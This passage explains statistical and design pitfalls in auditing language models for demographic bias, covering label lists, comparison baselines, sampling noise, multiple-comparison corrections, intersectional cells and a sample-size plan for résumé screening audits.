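Some HolisticBias labels are compliments or insults, such as "gorgeous" and "hideous" on the body type axis and "trailer trash" on the socioeconomic axis. BlenderBot's replies often expressed envy when users called themselves "swole" or "strong", but not when they called themselves "disabled" or "alcoholic". Envy is a reasonable response to a boast. Different replies to "hideous" and "gorgeous" likewise reflect the meanings of the words, and reveal little about how a model treats people of different appearance.

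The same problem arose before chatbots, in tests of word embeddings. These tests use "seed words" to stand for each group or idea, much as an audit uses labels. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 influential papers. One set for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", so a test that used it would find older people uglier almost by definition. A set for domestic work included "mom", which builds in the link with women that a researcher might want to measure.

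Changing the seed words used to represent a group can change a finding. In one study, researchers trained embeddings on book reviews and measured how close six published sets of words for women were to a set of unpleasant words. One set included "woman", "girl" and "she", while another included "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman". The sets gave consistent results in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history and biography, so a researcher asking which genre portrays women more negatively could reach different conclusions depending on the set. Two other sets, of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans, both contained "Harris" and "Robinson", and the test barely distinguished them.

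Antoniak and Mimno studied fixed word embeddings trained on fairly small collections of text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a modern chatbot. But their warning about copying lists still applies. Seven of the 18 papers reused seeds from earlier work, and researchers still reuse lists today. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) tests language models with a list of "marginalized identities" adopted from a 2025 study. The list includes "cake", "candy", "chocolate" and "fries", along with "Johnson" and "Turner". The foods may have come from a test about body weight, but here they count as identities, so a model's associations with cake enter the same score as its associations with Muslims.

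### Awkward grammar and mismatched pairs

HolisticBias places most labels before a noun, whether or not they fit there. "Gig worker" and "half-timer" are nouns, so the list produces phrases like "a gig worker grandma". "Half-timer" was among the least probable labels for GPT-2 on its axis. The odd grammar is a simpler explanation for this than anything GPT-2 learned about part-time work, though both are possible. Rewording the phrases, for example as "a grandma who does gig work", would fix the grammar and show whether the result changes.

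The template affects how much scores can differ between labels. The offensiveness classifier's ratings had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points across labels in "I love [people of this kind]" but only 1 point in "I hate [people of this kind]". An auditor who used only the second template would find almost no differences between labels, because nearly every rating was already close to the maximum of 100%.

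Handwritten pairs have other faults. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two sets of sentences about pronouns and occupations, WinoBias and Winogender. The title refers to a StereoSet item, supposedly about race, whose opening sentence says that the writer likes Norwegian salmon. Four of the researchers drew up a list of faults and then checked samples of about 100 tests from each set:

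| Test set | No faults found | No faults beyond basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, solvable by grammar | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

The basic errors include typos, bad grammar and changing two things at once. Correcting them would barely help, since at least 90% of the StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs samples would still have a deeper fault. Some of these verdicts are matters of judgement, and a fault in a pair doesn't always change its score. But several kinds bear directly on labels:

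- **Labels from different axes.** CrowS-Pairs replaces "poor" with "white" 18 times and "mentally ill" with "white" seven times. A preference for one sentence could concern money, health or race.
- **Unequal plausibility.** In one pair, a woman is afraid to call the police because she is either "undocumented" or "a citizen". A model should find the first more likely, since it makes more sense.
- **Different everyday contexts.** Another pair has a construction worker's "wheelbarrow" or "wheelchair" stuck in gravel. The model may prefer "wheelbarrow" because of the gravel and the building site, whatever it associates with disability.

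In the loan audit, the equivalent mistake would be to compare "a Muslim applicant" with "a white applicant". An audit needs to compare each label with another from the same axis, and both labels have to make sense in the template.

### Twenty-eight labels for old people

The age axis in HolisticBias has 28 labels for old people and 14 for young people. Suppose the bank's model approves applicants 74% of the time with every "old" label and 82% of the time with every "young" one. Averaging over the 42 labels gives

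(28 × 74 + 14 × 82) / 42 = 76.7%

Young applicants are 5.3 points above this average and old applicants only 2.7 points below it. The disadvantage looks half as large as the advantage because old people have twice as many labels, which pulls the average towards them. Adding ten more words for "old" would shrink their apparent disadvantage further without any change in the model.

Averaging within each category first fixes this. The old category then has a rate of 74% and the young one 82%, so each is 4 points from the overall average of 78%. If a category contains near-duplicates, such as "70-year-old" and "seventy-year-old", the auditor should average those before averaging the category, so that one age doesn't count twice.

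Duplicates also distort Likelihood Bias, as they did for disability. The 42 labels form 861 pairs, but only 28 × 14 = 392 compare an old label with a young one. A score of 46% could mean that every old label differs from every young one, or it could come entirely from differences between labels for the same age group, such as "elderly" and "spry". Counting only pairs from different categories removes the ambiguity.

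For a variance score such as Full Gen Bias, the auditor can separate the two sources. If every category has the same number of labels,

variance across labels = variance between category averages + average variance within categories

Suppose the approval rates are 82% for "young", 82% for "30-year-old", 78% for "70-year-old" and 70% for "elderly". The variance across all four labels is 24. The average is 82% for the young category and 74% for the old one, and the variance between these averages is 16. The remaining 8 comes from the gap between "70-year-old" and "elderly", so a third of the apparent age bias depends on which label the auditor picked for old people. Some variation within a category can be genuine, as when a model treats 95-year-olds differently from 65-year-olds, so auditors should examine the within-category variance before discarding it.

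### Choosing the comparison group

Every gap also depends on the label on the other side of the subtraction. There are three common choices: a named majority, a person with no label, and the average of all the groups. Suppose the bank's model gives these approval rates:

| Label | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| "an applicant" | 82% |
| "a straight applicant" | 78% |
| "a gay applicant" | 76% |
| "a bisexual applicant" | 74% |

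The rate for gay applicants is 76%, which is 2 points below the rate for straight applicants, 6 points below the rate for the unlabelled applicant, and equal to the average for the three named groups.

Much of the difference arises because people rarely state a majority identity, a pattern linguists call markedness. Writers mention that a chief executive is a woman or that a president is Black, but usually leave "male" and "white" unsaid. "A straight applicant" is therefore an unusual phrase, and the model may score it lower for that reason. Here, mentioning any orientation lowers the score by at least 4 points, and describing the applicant as gay instead of straight lowers it by 2 more.

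Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, found what looks like this effect with racial labels. They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. They filled templates with six racial labels, as in a sentence praising a show of "Asian" or "White" heritage. On the main set of templates, most models wrongly classified sentences with "White" as negative more often than average. The pattern also appeared, with more noise, when they asked models without the extra training to classify the sentences.

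They doubt that the models are biased against white people and suggest instead that the training text rarely mentions whiteness explicitly. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by adding sentences with no racial label. Text that names whiteness may also be about racial conflict more often than other text, which would make the word seem negative for a reason other than rarity. Rarity alone doesn't explain why sentences about African Americans often had raised error rates too, since writers often state that someone is Black.

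The effect may be weaker in some newer models. Averaged over three sets of templates, the largest difference between any two races in the rate of false "negative" verdicts was 21 percentage points for Llama 2 13B and 2 points for Llama 3 8B. But it was 4 points for the smallest OPT model, which is older than both, so age alone doesn't explain the difference.

Kohankhaki and colleagues used the average of all groups as their baseline:

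gap = error rate for the group − average error rate over all groups

Comparing each group with the average across all labels treats no group as the norm, but one unusual label changes every group's gap. If the error rate is 16% for "White" and 10% for each of the other five labels, the average is 11%. "White" then has a gap of +5 points and every other group has a gap of −1, so the model appears to favour them slightly. Adding or removing a group also changes the other groups' gaps, which makes this baseline a poor choice for comparing audits.

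Comparing a group with both a named majority and an unlabelled person solves part of the problem. The 2026 version of *Unequal Voices*, by Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, does this for queer identities. It uses 20 queer phrases such as "trans woman" and "gay man", nine "marked non-queer" phrases such as "cis man" and "straight woman", and three unmarked ones: "man", "woman" and "person". Four models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5, held short conversations or wrote letters in everyday settings, such as a tenant talking to a landlord or a patient to a doctor. If the study had compared "gay man" only with "man", any difference might have come simply from mentioning orientation, since an instruction to play "a gay man" suggests that being gay is relevant to the scene.

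They sorted the texts by topic and measured how far two groups' topics differed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

P and Q are the shares of each topic in the two groups' texts, and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the groups have no topics in common. If 30% of one group's texts and 10% of the other's are about family conflict, and the rest are about holiday plans, the divergence is about 0.05.

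The topics in the queer texts differed significantly from those in both other sets, for every model and setting, so mentioning an orientation or gender identity can't account for the whole difference. Queer characters talked more about pronouns, discrimination and conflict over their identity, while doctors steered queer patients towards sexual health or transition. In some settings, the size of the difference depended on the comparison group, but in others, including letters of recommendation from two of the models, it was about the same with either group.

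Of the 20 queer phrases, 12 concern gender identity, and "trans" and "transgender" appear as separate labels. A finding about "queer" characters therefore depends more on transgender and non-binary characters than on gay and lesbian ones. Averaging within each identity first would give gay and lesbian characters more weight.

Most audits should use the explicitly named majority group as the main comparison, because both prompts then mention the same characteristic. They should also report results for a person with no label, since most real applicants don't state that they are straight or nondisabled. This unlabelled baseline isn't neutral, though, if the model treats the person as young or white by default, as several models did in earlier tests. The difference between the two baselines estimates the effect of mentioning the characteristic at all.

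### Four checks on the wording

The auditor can add nonce words, which are made-up labels similar in length and form to the real ones. Several are necessary because any one may resemble a real word. Suppose the bank's model approves "an applicant" 82% of the time, "an autistic applicant" 81% and "a neurodivergent applicant" 76%. If the nonce words also average 76%, the low figure for "neurodivergent" may be a response to an unfamiliar word. If they average 82%, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation. A current model may well ask what a nonce word such as "blicket" means, and the auditor needs to count those replies separately. This check complements a placebo such as a hobby, which adds irrelevant information in familiar words.

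Auditors should test each important group under at least two accepted labels, because a gap that appears under both is less likely to come from the wording. The synonyms must not add facts. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025) replaces age labels with descriptions such as "a grandmother living in a nursing home" and "a daughter who is a college freshman". These descriptions are useful, but they also convey health, education and family role, so they can't show whether "elderly" and "older" give the same result. Auditors can also vary the rest of the prompt. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) collected 30 answers for every combination of model, scenario, language and group, with three for each wording of the scenario, so that quirks of phrasing would tend to cancel out. Averaging works if the wordings are equally natural, but auditors should also report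 the range, since an average can hide one label with a very large gap.

In frequency matching, an auditor compares labels that are about equally common in a large public collection of text. This only approximates how common they are in the model's training data, which companies seldom publish. Some pairs, such as "gay" and "cisgender", cannot be matched, and then the best option is to publish the counts beside the results, as the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) recommends. A simple correction for rarity may fail. In the survey's figures, the average perplexity was 6,946 for "black" and 686 for "negroes", so the model predicted the far more common word worse. The survey also suggests converting outdated terms to current ones before scoring, but then the auditor cannot test the outdated terms.

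When a program scores the tone of a reply, the label itself can affect the score, as AccessEval's long category names may have done. To prevent this, Smith and colleagues replaced every label in BlenderBot's replies with "left-handed" before running the classifier. Replies about an "alcoholic dad" and a "wealthy dad" then both mention a left-handed dad, so only the rest of the text can make their scores differ. The substitute has to fit the grammar, because *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) warns that models acting as judges are fragile when a text contains surface errors.

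Masking removes the label but leaves the content that the label prompted. Ghosal and colleagues deleted all identity terms from a sample of their texts and asked LGBTQ+ readers to guess whether each character was queer. They estimate that 38% of Gemma 3's queer texts and 74% of Llama 3.3's still contained a clear sign that the character was queer. A score difference that remains after masking must come from what the model wrote rather than from the scoring program's reaction to the label. The model may still have been responding to the wording of the prompt, which only the other three checks can test.

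## How many categories an audit can support

Narrow categories, like long label lists, leave fewer of the available responses for each group, so each group's result is noisier. Broad categories give more precise averages but can hide differences between the people in them.

### Opposite gaps inside one category

Suppose an employer's model shortlists 60% of white applicants, 66% of Korean-American applicants and 54% of Filipino-American applicants. An audit with a single "Asian" category, half of it Korean-American and half Filipino-American, would report

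(66 + 54) / 2 = 60%

and therefore no gap, although one group is 6 points ahead of white applicants and the other is 6 points behind. With three Korean-American applicants for every Filipino-American one, the same model would appear to favour Asian applicants by 3 points.

VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, scored otherwise identical résumés. Women received about 0.45 points more than men. A merged "minority" category of women and Black candidates also scored higher than white men, but Black men alone scored lower.

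Keeping separate results for each narrow category, as with ages and census labels, prevents this kind of loss. But narrow categories produce gaps even when the model is fair.

### Why more categories show more bias

Take a model that shortlists everyone at a true rate of 50%, and collect 100 independent responses for each group. Each group's measured rate then has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The more groups there are, the further apart the luckiest and unluckiest are likely to be:

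| Groups | Expected distance between highest and lowest, 100 responses per group | The same, 1,000 responses shared between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 5 | 12 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 15 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 26 points |

For the same fair model, an auditor who reported the largest gap between groups would find three times as much apparent bias with 20 groups as with two.

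New York City's impact ratio divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so adding groups tends to lower the smallest ratio by chance alone. With 14 combinations of sex and race, 100 applicants in each and a true selection rate of 50% for all, the highest observed rate would typically be about 58.5% and the lowest about 41.5%. The lowest impact ratio would then be about 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the tool treats every group alike.

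Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, some of which are built into fairness software from Microsoft, IBM and LinkedIn. All six overestimated the differences on average, and they could calculate the size of the overestimate for one of them, the variance.

Write each group's measured rate as Yₖ = μₖ + eₖ, where μₖ is the true rate and eₖ is a random error that averages zero and has variance σₖ². A group's distance from the average of the K groups is then

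Yₖ − Ȳ = (μₖ − μ̄) + (eₖ − ē)

Squaring this gives a term for the true differences, a term for the errors, and a product of the two. The product averages zero because the errors do. Adding up the groups and dividing by K − 1 leaves

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average of σₖ²

The second term is sampling noise, and an auditor can estimate it and subtract it:

corrected variance = measured variance − average of Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

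where nₖ is the number of responses for group k. In the example with 100 responses per group, the noise term is about 25 squared points. If the measured variance is 34, the corrected variance is 9, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 3 points, not 5.8. If the result is negative, the auditor reports zero. The Full Gen Bias score from HolisticBias is also a variance across labels, so it includes noise of this kind.

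The corrected figure also needs a margin of error, and bootstrapping, a common way to calculate one, fails if the noise is subtracted only once. Bootstrapping repeatedly draws new samples from the existing responses and recalculates the result each time, which adds a second round of noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true rates, so the correct result was zero. None of the nominal 95% intervals contained zero after a single correction, but at least 99% did after a "double correction", which subtracts nearly twice as much.

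They also tested a program that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Eight age groups and five racial groups made 40 combinations, and the oldest age group had only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. Without correction, the program seemed clearly better at spotting high earners in some racial and age groups than in others. With the double correction, the intervals included zero, so the data were not enough to tell whether the program was fair.

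### False alarms among many comparisons

Testing every pair of groups separately also produces false alarms. Twenty groups form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, the tests would wrongly flag a fair model 9 or 10 times on average.

The simplest remedy is to make fewer comparisons. If the auditor chooses one comparison group in advance and tests the other 19 against it, the expected number of false alarms falls to about one. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 19 tests, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.0026. For 190 tests, the threshold is 0.00026, so real but modest gaps are easy to miss.

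*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) shows how correcting for multiple tests can change which results are significant. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. After correction for 14 tests, which set the significance threshold at 0.0036, two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant.

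An auditor can still use results that fail a correction for multiple comparisons. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) treats résumé gaps that pass the correction as confirmed and the rest as leads for further testing. One model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it carried a name suggesting any of six race-gender groups, and five of the six penalties passed. Since white men were penalised too, the model may have been reacting more to the presence of a name than to any group. A second model penalised only Black men in one test, but that result did not pass.

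For a long exploratory list, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict alternative to Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, while Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm.

### Intersectional cells

An intersectional cell is a group defined by several axes at once. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender explains alone. Averages on a single axis can miss it completely:

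| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| Black | 56% | 64% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

There is no gap by race and none by gender, yet the model shortlists Black men 8 points less often than white men.

A single-axis result can also mislead readers about who is disadvantaged. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) tested how well models matched résumés with job descriptions when only the names changed. The models favoured female-associated names in 11% of tests, according to a summary by the University of Washington (2024). That figure suggests that men had the advantage, but the models never favoured Black men's names over white men's.

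Each added attribute multiplies the number of cells. Five racial categories and three genders make 15 cells, four age groups raise that to 60, and six religions would raise it to 360. In records of real people, many cells are nearly empty. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 are women. Of those women, 620 are over 80, and only six of these are Hispanic. A label audit can fill every cell with invented applicants, so its limits are cost and the number of realistic prompts.

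An audit should leave out impossible combinations, such as "a straight lesbian", "a Latina man", or a 25-year-old with 20 years of work experience. There is no reason to leave out combinations that are merely rare, such as a 70-year-old non-binary Native American applicant, when the applicants are invented.

### Half a million stories

The largest study of intersectional bias in generated stories left identity out of the prompts. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, collected 500,000 stories from five models of 2023, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0. They estimated each character's race from the name and gender from the pronouns. Half the prompts asked for a character with more power and one with less, such as a star student who tutors a struggling one. Their score is

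subordination ratio = group's share of the less powerful characters / group's share of the more powerful ones

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often in the weaker role. In stories about school, the typical ratio was 0.45 for Asian women and 7.70 for Asian men. Merging the two groups could have hidden both results. If 1,000 Asian star students included 924 women and 76 men, these ratios would imply about 416 women and 585 men among the struggling students in the same number of stories, and a combined ratio of 1.0. In stories about work, by contrast, the ratio was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.86 for Asian men, the latter too close to 1 to tell which role was more common.

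Shieh and colleagues also calculated the ratio using names strongly associated with one race. Of the 120 combinations of race, gender, model and setting for Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters, 104 had a ratio above 1. Of the 30 combinations for white characters, only one did. The two figures are not independent evidence, because the white share of the weaker roles has to fall when other groups' share rises. Still, 104 of 120 is far more than the roughly 60 expected by chance.

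The most extreme ratios are the least precise. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2025), a short summary of the research by Shieh and colleagues, reports that Claude made "Juan" a struggling student 1,380 times and a star student once. A second story with Juan as the star student would have halved the ratio from 1,380 to 690, though the direction of the difference is beyond doubt.

Even with 500,000 stories, some categories were almost empty. Characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5% of the total in four of the five models, and hardly any names strongly suggested a Native American or Pacific Islander character. Their rarity is a finding about the models, but measuring how a model treats these groups requires prompts that name them.

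### 120,000 invented people

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) had 12 models invent 10,000 people each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and included three by Mistral. The prompt asked for 20 "diverse user profiles" at a time, each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. The researchers then measured how strongly each of the first four characteristics predicted each of the last four, giving 16 scores per model.

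Their measure, Cramér's V, is 0 if two characteristics are unrelated and 1 if the link between them is as strong as possible:

V = √(χ² / (n × (s − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the characteristics were unrelated, n is the number of profiles, and s is the number of categories in the characteristic with fewer categories. The researchers rescaled V so that values above 1 mean a very strong link. The average over the 16 scores ranged from 0.68 for GPT-4o to 0.97 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5 scored 0.95, worse than the older GPT-3.5, which scored 0.80.

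Before scoring, the models' own descriptions were merged into broad categories. GPT-5 had used 1,128 different descriptions of ethnicity and Mistral Medium only 18, and both sets were reduced to the same six categories. Merging makes the models comparable, but it discards far more detail from GPT-5's descriptions.

Names had the highest scores, with an average of 1.11. Names do suggest class and ethnicity, but their scores may be high partly because the analysis included 50 names, compared with three genders and six ethnicities. When two characteristics are unrelated, chance alone produces a V of about √((l − 1)/n) before rescaling, where l is the larger number of categories and n is the number of profiles. With 2,000 profiles, that is 0.16 for 50 names and three social classes, but only 0.05 for six ethnicities and the same classes. Repeating the audit with 5,000 to 20,000 profiles gave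 similar scores for most pairings. Scores were least stable for name and occupation, the pairing with the most combinations.

In the intersectional analysis, six models, including GPT-5, often portrayed bisexual men as lower-class, while gay and heterosexual men were spread more evenly across classes. GPT-5's social class scores were only moderate for gender (0.40) and sexual orientation (0.42), so neither would have drawn attention to bisexual men. But Cao and colleagues chart the combined results without a score or significance test, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is noise.

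The profiles are also not fully independent, because each reply contained 20 people whom the model had to make "diverse". This means 10,000 profiles come from about 500 replies. Mistral Medium produced 2,060 duplicates per 10,000 profiles, compared with three for GPT-5. The researchers removed duplicates, which also removed some of the combinations that a model repeats most.

### Estimating small cells

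An auditor with 25 responses in a cell has three options. With no pooling, the cell's own rate stands, however noisy. With complete pooling, every cell gets the overall average, which, as *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) points out, is of little use to anyone interested in subgroups. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each cell towards the average, and moves small cells furthest:

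estimate = overall rate + w × (cell's rate − overall rate), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

τ² is the variance of the true rates across cells, which the auditor can estimate with the correction by Lum and colleagues, and σ² is the cell's sampling variance. Suppose the overall rate is 50%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and one cell has a measured rate of 30%. With 25 responses, σ² is about 100 squared points, so w = 25/125 = 0.2 and the estimate is 46%. With 400 responses, w = 0.8 and the estimate is 34%.

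Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version that also uses data from related cells. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can use results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. In tests on the diabetes data, this method and two simpler kinds of partial pooling were much more accurate than separate averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The flexible version's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still about as reliable as they should be.

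The same framework can test whether a cell's gap is larger than the sum of the gaps for the groups it combines. If Black applicants are 3 points behind and women 2, a model that just adds the gaps predicts that Black women will be 5 points behind. The auditor then checks whether terms for specific combinations improve the fit.

If a model treats one small group very badly, partial pooling will make that treatment look milder than it is, so the auditor should publish the raw rate and the number of responses alongside the pooled estimate. Partial pooling is still better than merging small groups into "other", which Herlihy and colleagues criticise because the merged groups may have little in common.

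### A plan for auditing résumé screening

Suppose the employer wants to test its model with five racial categories (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Native American), three genders (men, women and non-binary people) and four ages (25, 40, 55 and 70). That makes 60 cells.

**Sample size.** To detect a gap between two cells, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p(1 − p) / gap²

responses. The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real gap. With p = 50%, the most demanding case, a 5-point gap requires about 1,600 independent responses in each cell, or 96,000 in all. Running a second wording at full size would double that. Correcting for all 1,770 pairs of cells would take more than 300,000 responses with a single wording. And 5 points is a large gap: every racial gap that Gao and colleagues found was about 3 points or less. Detecting 2 points would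 take 9,800 responses per cell.

**Independent responses.** The auditor can't get 1,600 independent responses by submitting one résumé 1,600 times. That would measure very precisely how the model treats that résumé, which may be unusual. A common approximation is

effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of responses per résumé and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same résumé. With 16 résumés, 100 responses to each and ρ = 0.1, the 1,600 responses are worth about 147. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, ρ is 1 and they are worth 16.

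Varying the prompt helps. *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* combined ten openings with ten endings to make 100 prompts and ran each five times. Gao and colleagues used four pairs of résumés for each of 6,006 real job postings, and treated each posting as one unit when calculating the margin of error.

Their use of matched pairs also reduces the number of responses needed, because differences in quality between résumés cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two applicants different answers in only 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs, 953 in favour of the white name and 443 in favour of the Black one. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024 = 2.12 points, with a standard error of (√1,396)/24,024, or 0.16 points. With unrelated résumés and a 50% callback rate, the standard error would have been 0.46 points.

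**A smaller test.** The employer can therefore write 400 different résumés, each for a different job, and run every one through all 60 cells once. This takes 24,000 responses, a quarter of the original number. The cells stay separate in the data, and the auditor merges them only for reporting:

| Comparison | Groups | Responses per group | Smallest gap the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|---|
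| Gender | 3 | 8,000 | 2.2 points |
| Age | 4 | 6,000 | 2.6 points |
| Race | 5 | 4,800 | 2.9 points |
| Gender and age | 12 | 2,000 | 4.4 points |
| Race and gender | 15 | 1,600 | 5.0 points |
| Race and age | 20 | 1,200 | 5.7 points |
| All three | 60 | 400 | 9.9 points |

These figures assume independent responses and apply to one comparison at a time. Matching should improve them, unless the gap varies a lot between résumés. The auditor should check this by resampling whole résumés, with all their responses.

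The three-way cells are too small for separate conclusions. Merging age 25 with 40 and age 55 with 70 leaves 30 cells of 800 responses each, enough to detect gaps of about 7 points. The auditor has to decide on such merges before seeing the results, since it would be easy afterward to choose ones that hide a gap. The auditor should still report each age separately on the age axis. Non-binary and Native American applicants keep their own categories.

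Near-synonyms such as "elderly" and "70-year-old" don't need separate cells. The auditor can use one accepted wording for half the résumés and another for the rest, without collecting more responses. The auditor should also drop résumés that make sense at only some ages. Listing only the last three years of work avoids giving a 25-year-old a long career, and choosing jobs that people enter at any age makes a 70-year-old applicant less odd. Names can't signal every group here, so a separate test with names could be limited to four cells: Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

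The auditor starts with nine planned comparisons: four racial categories against white applicants, two genders against men, and three ages against age 25. With a Bonferroni correction, each needs a p-value below 0.0056. The auditor then uses the corrected variance across the 60 cells to test whether they differ by more than chance. With 400 independent responses per cell, a fair model with a true rate of 50% would still show a gap of about 12 percentage points between its highest and lowest cells. Because all the cells share the same résumés, the simple formula Y(1 − Y)/n overstates the noise, and resampling whole résumés gives a better estimate.

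Partial pooling then gives an estimate for each cell. If four estimates look unusually low, the auditor retests those four cells and a comparison cell on 1,600 new résumés, adding 8,000 responses for a total of 32,000. The auditor reports a gap as a finding about a cell only if it reappears in the new responses.
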